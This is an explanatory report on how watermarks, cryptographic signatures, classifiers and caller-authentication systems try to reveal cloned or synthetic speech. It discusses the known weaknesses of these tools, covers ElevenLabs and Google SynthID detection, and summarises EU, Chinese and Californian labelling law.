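Keeping the detector secret makes it difficult to check Ruth's messages. If an app checks them on her phone, it needs a copy of the detector, which somebody could extract. If the company runs the detector on its own servers, she has to send it her private messages and trust its answer. Releasing AudioSeal openly let independent researchers find its weaknesses, but a mark from the public version is poor evidence of where a clip came from.

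Keeping both networks private may still not be enough. Faziludeen, Sankar and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of watermarking AI-generated speech using AudioSeal*, took marks that AudioSeal had computed for one speaker and added them to another speaker's voice. Although AudioSeal fits each mark to its own clip, the transferred marks remained inaudible and resilient and moved the detector's scores away from those of unmarked speech. The researchers note that someone could do the same to genuine speech. They also found ways to lower the scores of properly marked speech. The two sets of scores then overlapped, so no threshold could reliably separate real speech from synthetic speech.

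They conclude that AudioSeal is unusable in practice. That is too strong for clips nobody has tampered with, where the scores are usually far apart, but the problem is serious when someone has a motive to discredit a recording. They also extend their doubts to watermarking in general, based on evidence from one system. Still, their result is a reason to ask for evidence when a company such as ElevenLabs says nobody can copy its watermark.

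### Separate keys for signing and checking

Signatures like those in Content Credentials do not need a secret detector, because the key that checks a signature cannot create one. Yang and colleagues hide a complete signature in the sound itself. The signer signs a short text, which could name the generator, and the software writes the text and signature into the strength and timing of selected frequencies. A forger who knows exactly where the data sits still cannot sign a new text. None of 544,128 checks with the wrong key succeeded.

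A signature needs far more bits than an ordinary payload. With its text and error correction, it took 1,160 bits in the main test, compared with AudioSeal's 16, and needed at least 4.1 seconds of sound. The software verified at least 98.3% of 1,905 ten-second clips under each of eight conditions. The clips had a PESQ score of 3.82 before any editing.

However, the test conditions were mild. The researchers report reliable results with MP3 and Opus at 96 kilobits a second or more, but voice messages typically use much less. The signature remained readable in 83% of 300 clips after processing by one speech-cleanup program and 62% after another, both at their standard settings. The researchers also say that the signature's robustness to neural codecs remains limited. The method therefore suits a broadcaster's archive better than personal voice messages.

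By default, the signature also covers only the hidden text, so a forger could move a valid text and signature from a synthetic clip into a real recording of Owen. An optional mode prevents this by also signing a summary of the sound. It rejected all 195 signatures that the researchers successfully transferred to unrelated clips, and another 195 transferred to the most similar recordings they could find. The mode lowered PESQ by only about another 0.04. Separate keys can therefore support the third premise if the signature is tied to the speech and survives long enough for somebody to check it.

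Yang and colleagues suggest adding a neural watermark and then a signature. When they tried this with AudioSeal on 300 clips, its 16-bit message survived intact under all eight conditions. But heavy compression would probably destroy the signature first, leaving Ruth with only the watermark, which is easier to forge.

### How watermarks mislead speech classifiers

A speech classifier may not be an independent check when a watermark is missing or suspect. It learns whatever best separates the synthetic clips from the genuine ones in its training data, so if only the synthetic clips carry a watermark, it may learn to recognise the watermark instead of the traces of synthesis.

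Müller and Debus trained two copies of the same classifier on a standard collection of real and synthetic speech. For one copy, they added PerTh, Resemble AI's watermark, to every synthetic training clip. They trained the other, the control, on unmarked data. When they later added PerTh to genuine recordings, the watermark-trained copy flagged 58% of them as synthetic, while the control flagged 0.3%. The watermark-trained copy also missed 80% of unmarked synthetic clips, compared with 37% for the control. But its error rate was below 1% when the synthetic clips were marked and the genuine ones were not, so a developer who tested it only on such data would think it worked very well. Two other classifier designs showed the same pattern.

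The researchers then tested a commercial classifier on 100 genuine English clips. It wrongly flagged 4% of them before marking and 13% after the researchers added the PerTh watermark. The vendor confirmed that its training data contained a lot of speech with this watermark. The classifier flagged 7% of the clips with AudioSeal's mark, a rise that could easily be chance with so few clips, and none with WavMark's. Four watermarks together produced a rate of only 8%, lower than PerTh alone, so exposure in training may not be the whole explanation. The classifier still caught nearly all unmarked synthetic clips, so it had evidently learned real traces of synthesis too, but it could mistake genuine recordings for fakes.

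This matters if somebody forges a PerTh watermark on a real recording of Owen. The watermark detector would report the mark, and a classifier with this weakness would be more likely to call the speech synthetic. A checker who counted these as two independent findings would be too confident that the recording was fake. The marks Owen puts on his own recordings to catch future clones could also make a classifier more likely to call those recordings synthetic, if many clones in its training data had inherited the marks.

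Müller and Debus address this by training the classifier on a marked and an unmarked copy of every clip, so that the watermark no longer distinguishes genuine speech from synthetic. After this training, adding PerTh to genuine speech changed the false positive rate by less than one percentage point, and performance on unmarked speech returned to about the control's level. Müller works for Resemble AI, which has an interest in the problem being easy to fix, though the finding that its own watermark causes the problem goes against that interest.

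The researchers tried the remedy only with PerTh. To apply it to other watermarks, a classifier's developer would need the tools that add them, and companies that guard those tools against forgers have a reason not to share them.

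## Which synthetic speech carries a mark and who can check it

A watermark that reaches Ruth intact helps her only if the fraudster's generator added it and someone runs the matching detector. Several large companies began marking synthetic speech in 2026. One was ElevenLabs, a prominent seller of synthetic and cloned voices, which had previously offered the public only a speech classifier.

### From a classifier to a watermark at ElevenLabs

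ElevenLabs' classifier, launched in June 2023, estimates whether a clip came from the company's own models. ElevenLabs claimed at the time that it was more than 99% accurate on unmodified audio and more than 90% accurate after compression or added echo, but less accurate after heavier processing.

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a robocall in which a cloned voice of President Biden discouraged them from voting in the Democratic primary. Paul Carpenter, the street magician who made the recording, confirmed that he had used ElevenLabs. For *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*, Tuquero (2024) uploaded a copy from the state attorney general's office to ElevenLabs's own classifier, which put the chance that ElevenLabs had generated it at 2%. The security company Pindrop reported a score of 84% from the same tool, possibly with a different copy. The clone was made for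 a phone call, and a computer scientist whom Tuquero interviewed named compression as a possible cause of the low score. One clip is not enough to estimate the classifier's error rate.

ElevenLabs also warned on its *AI Speech Classifier* page that the classifier did not reliably classify speech from its Eleven v3 model, and the company now says it works only on speech from older models. For unmodified files, ElevenLabs reports 99% precision and 80% recall in its *Audio detector* documentation, meaning that 99% of the classifier's flags were correct and it caught 80% of the company's clips.

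The 99% figure depends on what share of the test clips were synthetic, which the company does not say. If half were, the false positive rate was about 0.8%. On a platform where one clip in 100 came from ElevenLabs, roughly half of the classifier's flags would be wrong.

ElevenLabs began adding SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, in June 2026. *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID* (Sood, 2026) reported the launch on 26 June. Fletcher says the company started with text-to-speech by free users. That may have left out much cloned speech, because Tuquero reports that voice cloning came with paid plans in 2024, starting at $1 a month.

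ElevenLabs then extended its watermark to some paid features. In *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, the company said it would add all subscription levels, along with music, sound effects and dubbing, during July 2026. It also said that none of its audio from before June 2026 carries a watermark. Customers can also use other developers' models through ElevenLabs, and speech from those models generally has no watermark. The fraudster could therefore get an unmarked clip through ElevenLabs even though the company marks its own speech.

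Fletcher reports that SynthID had a high detection rate and a low false positive rate in the company's tests, but gives neither figure. The robocall test used the old classifier, so it does not show how well the watermark works.

### Detectors that read different marks

Anyone with a free ElevenLabs account can upload a clip to the company's Audio Detector. The software looks for the watermark first and runs the old classifier if it finds none. Either check can produce a positive result, so a checker needs to know which one did.

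Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on 7 October 2026. Simons (2026), *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that the detector reads marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, and that Google has promised support for Apple's. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page names the same partners. ElevenLabs also uses SynthID but is not on the list. ElevenLabs' *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated* says that the SynthID checks in Gemini, Google Search and Chrome cannot yet read ElevenLabs' marks, and the company's documentation says no other platform can. ElevenLabs also says its own detector does not read SynthID marks from Google, NVIDIA or OpenAI.

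| Tool | Marks it reads in audio | Access |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Audio Detector | ElevenLabs' SynthID marks | Free ElevenLabs account |
| Google's SynthID Detector | SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao | Google, Apple or OpenAI account |
| OpenAI's verification page | OpenAI's marks | Public web page, and an interface for developers |
| Resemble Watermarker | Resemble AI's marks, some SynthID marks and Content Credentials | Interface for developers |
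| PerTh's open-source detector | PerTh | Anyone able to run the code |

Ruth doesn't know which generator the fraudster used, so she would have to try several of these tools. A clean result from Google's detector might reassure her even if the clip carried an ElevenLabs watermark with the same brand name. She would also need a file to upload, which is easy enough to get for the voice message, but she would have had to record the phone call.

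OpenAI lets developers build its check into their own applications, so a messaging app could test voice messages as they arrive, without the recipient having to do it. The app would need a similar arrangement with every other company that marks speech. OpenAI's coverage varies by product and model. Its supported audio carries only a SynthID watermark, while its images also carry Content Credentials.

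### Resemble AI's tools and open generators

Resemble AI, which developed the PerTh watermark, has largely left the voice-generation business and now sells watermarking and detection. Its chief executive, Ahmed (2026), says in *Why a former voice AI company went all in on deepfake detection* that the company still supports existing voice customers but takes no new ones. Its *Resemble Watermarker* adds marks to audio, images, video and text, and the company says the tool also reads SynthID and Content Credentials. It presumably cannot read every SynthID mark, since ElevenLabs says no other platform can read its watermarks.

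Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* tested 16 speech classifiers, including Resemble AI's, on 4,524 English clips of real speech and commercial voice clones, keeping the correct answers private. Resemble AI came first with 98.05% accuracy, wrongly flagging 2.5% of the real clips and missing 1.4% of the clones. Other companies took the lead in later rounds, and Podonos, which evaluates voice AI, has also worked with Resemble AI on testing one of its speech models. The result is still better evidence than Ahmed's claim of 99.5% accuracy.

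If one clip in 100 on a platform were synthetic, the classifier's 2.5% false positive rate would mean that more than two-thirds of the clips it flagged were genuine speech.

Resemble AI's Chatterbox models are free for anyone to download. *Chatterbox Multilingual v3* (Jin, 2026) describes a version for 25 languages that adds the PerTh watermark to everything people generate with it on their own computers. The company's *Chatterbox Turbo* page includes code for reading the mark, so people can check for it without the company's permission.

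Chatterbox's licence lets users change the code, so a fraudster can delete the step that adds the PerTh watermark. Honest businesses may also produce unmarked speech, because NVIDIA distributes a faster version of the model for commercial use, and customers who want the watermark in that version have to ask Resemble AI for a separate key. The watermark shows that Chatterbox made the clip but doesn't identify the version or the user.

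Chatterbox has many open competitors. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, a study of Resemble AI's classifier, used eight open voice-cloning models, and only two of them were versions of Chatterbox. Many publicly available models still add no mark, according to the news report *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia* (May 2026), so a fraudster can use one of these without having to remove a mark.

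### What partial adoption does to a negative result

The SynthID watermark had been added to 60,000 years' worth of audio by May 2026, according to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026). This total doesn't show what share of synthetic speech carries a mark. Estimating that share would require testing each generator's output and measuring how much speech people make with it, including on their own computers.

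In a hypothetical example, a platform handles 1,000,000 clips, of which 10,000 are synthetic and 4,000 of those carry a mark. A single detector that can read every type of mark catches 98% of the marked clips and wrongly flags 0.1% of the unmarked ones. It flags 3,920 marked clips and about 1,000 others, nearly all of them genuine, so about four flags in five are correct.

The detector misses 80 marked clips and nearly all of the 6,000 synthetic clips that never had a mark, so about 6,070 synthetic clips pass. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that a given clip is synthetic only from 1% to 0.6%. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

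| Synthetic clips with a mark | Detector | Synthetic clips that pass | Chance of synthesis after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | As above | about 6,070 | 0.61% |
| 40% | No errors at all | 6,000 | 0.60% |
| 40% | Reads only a quarter of the marks | about 9,010 | 0.90% |
| 90% | As above | about 1,180 | 0.12% |

A perfect detector would barely improve on the original one, while wider marking would help a great deal. If Ruth tries a single company's tool, her position is closer to the third row. Running four such tools would recover the lost coverage, but if each wrongly flagged 0.1% of genuine clips, and each flagged different ones, together they would wrongly flag about 4,000 clips, as many as they would flag correctly.

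If Ruth starts with a 50% chance that her message is synthetic and 40% of such clones carry a mark, a negative result from the same detector lowers the chance to about 38%. If fraudsters avoid generators that mark their speech, so that only 10% of their clones carry a mark, a negative result lowers the chance only to about 47%.

### Legal duties to mark synthetic audio

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026. The four extra months come from an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the EU published on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas'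 *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Providers do not have to mark content already in circulation before 2 August, though Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the European Commission recommends doing so where feasible.

The Act requires marking methods that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible, but it does not name a particular watermark. Neither ElevenLabs's nor Google's public detector reads the other company's SynthID marks, so the two fall short of interoperability in the ordinary sense. Companies can follow a voluntary code, which the European Commission published on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The first section of the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* covers how providers should mark audio and make the marks detectable.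 OpenAI cites its commitments under the code as a reason for extending its marks to more kinds of content.

The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its duties, but not from those in Article 50. A developer who offers an open speech generator in the EU therefore has to provide for marking, even though users can remove it. People who use AI to make deepfakes also have to disclose it, but somebody trying to steal £2,000 is unlikely to do so. Article 50 does not require Ruth's phone company or messaging app to look for marks.

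China's rules go further on checking. The *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, require services to add an audible notice to synthetic speech, such as a spoken statement or a recognisable sound, and a hidden label to the file's metadata. They encourage watermarks but do not require them. Platforms that distribute content must check for the metadata label and tell users when they find it. A service may omit the audible notice at a user's request if it makes the user responsible for labelling and keeps a record. These duties apply to online services, so they do little about a model that a fraudster runs privately.

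California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of generators with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in synthetic audio and offer the public a free tool for detecting it. An amendment of October 2025 moved the start date to 2 August 2026. From January 2027, the amended Act also requires large platforms to look for provenance data and bars websites that host downloadable models from knowingly offering generators that add no disclosure. This last rule, which affects open models most directly, could make unmarked ones harder to find but would not remove copies that people already have.

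### Marking genuine callers instead

Two research teams reverse the approach by marking the real caller, so that the lack of a mark becomes the warning.

Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *CALLSHIELD*, designed a system for ordinary phone calls. Owen and Ruth first share a secret key, for example when they meet. During a call, their phones hide messages in the speech with a watermark based on AudioSeal:

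1. Owen's phone sends a short signal that it wants to prove its identity.
2. Ruth's phone replies with a random 128-bit challenge.
3. Owen's phone combines the challenge with the secret key to compute a 128-bit answer, and sends it.
4. Ruth's phone does the same calculation and confirms the call if the answers match.

A recording of an earlier call would not help the fraudster because each call has a new challenge. But the exchange is slow because the watermark carries one bit in every 40 milliseconds of speech. Error correction expands the challenge and the answer to 511 bits each, so each takes about 20 seconds to send. The whole process took 63 seconds on average, including repeats of failed messages, so Ruth would have to keep the conversation going for about a minute before she knew whether to trust the caller.

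The researchers tested CallShield on recorded phone conversations passed through a simulated phone line. It confirmed 99.2% of genuine callers on clean audio and more than 95% when they added distortions such as noise, echo and filtering. It never accepted a caller without the key in these tests. The distortions they list do not include phone codecs or noise reduction, and noise reduction nearly eliminated the watermarks in O'Reilly and colleagues' tests. CallShield identifies the phone that holds the key, so it cannot confirm who is speaking.

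*ULTRASOUND WATERMARK* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark tied to the caller's facial movements. The caller's phone plays sounds too high to hear and records their reflections from the caller's mouth, jaw and cheeks. Software combines these movements with the caller's speech to produce the watermark, and the recipient's phone checks throughout the call that the speech and movements match. A clip played from a computer has no matching facial movements. The system works over internet calls and adds less than a fifth of a second of delay.

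The researchers collected more than 1,700 recordings from 22 speakers on eight phones. By the end of training, the detector accepted about 93% of genuine samples. It wrongly accepted 1% of replayed or synthetic speech without ultrasound and none when the ultrasound came from unrelated movements. When the researchers paired the speech with ultrasound from another person saying the same sentence at the same time, the detector accepted 37% of the replayed clips and 30% of the synthetic ones. A fraudster who mouthed along to Owen's cloned voice might therefore have a fair chance of fooling the detector.

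He could also speak normally and use software to turn his voice into Owen's as he talks, so the phone would measure real facial movements. Hao and colleagues argue that the conversion takes too long, making the speech lag behind the movements of his face. But the fastest converter they timed needed only 36 milliseconds, so the delay may offer less protection as such software improves.

Both systems need far fewer people to cooperate than marking synthetic speech does. Ruth and Owen could adopt one without waiting for every developer of a speech generator to take part. But they would both need the same system on their phones, and neither system covers the voice message the fraudster sent first. Ruth would also have to decide what to do about calls that fail the check. If the caller said Owen's phone had broken in the crash and he was using a stranger's, her phone would show the call as unverified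 whether or not the story was true.
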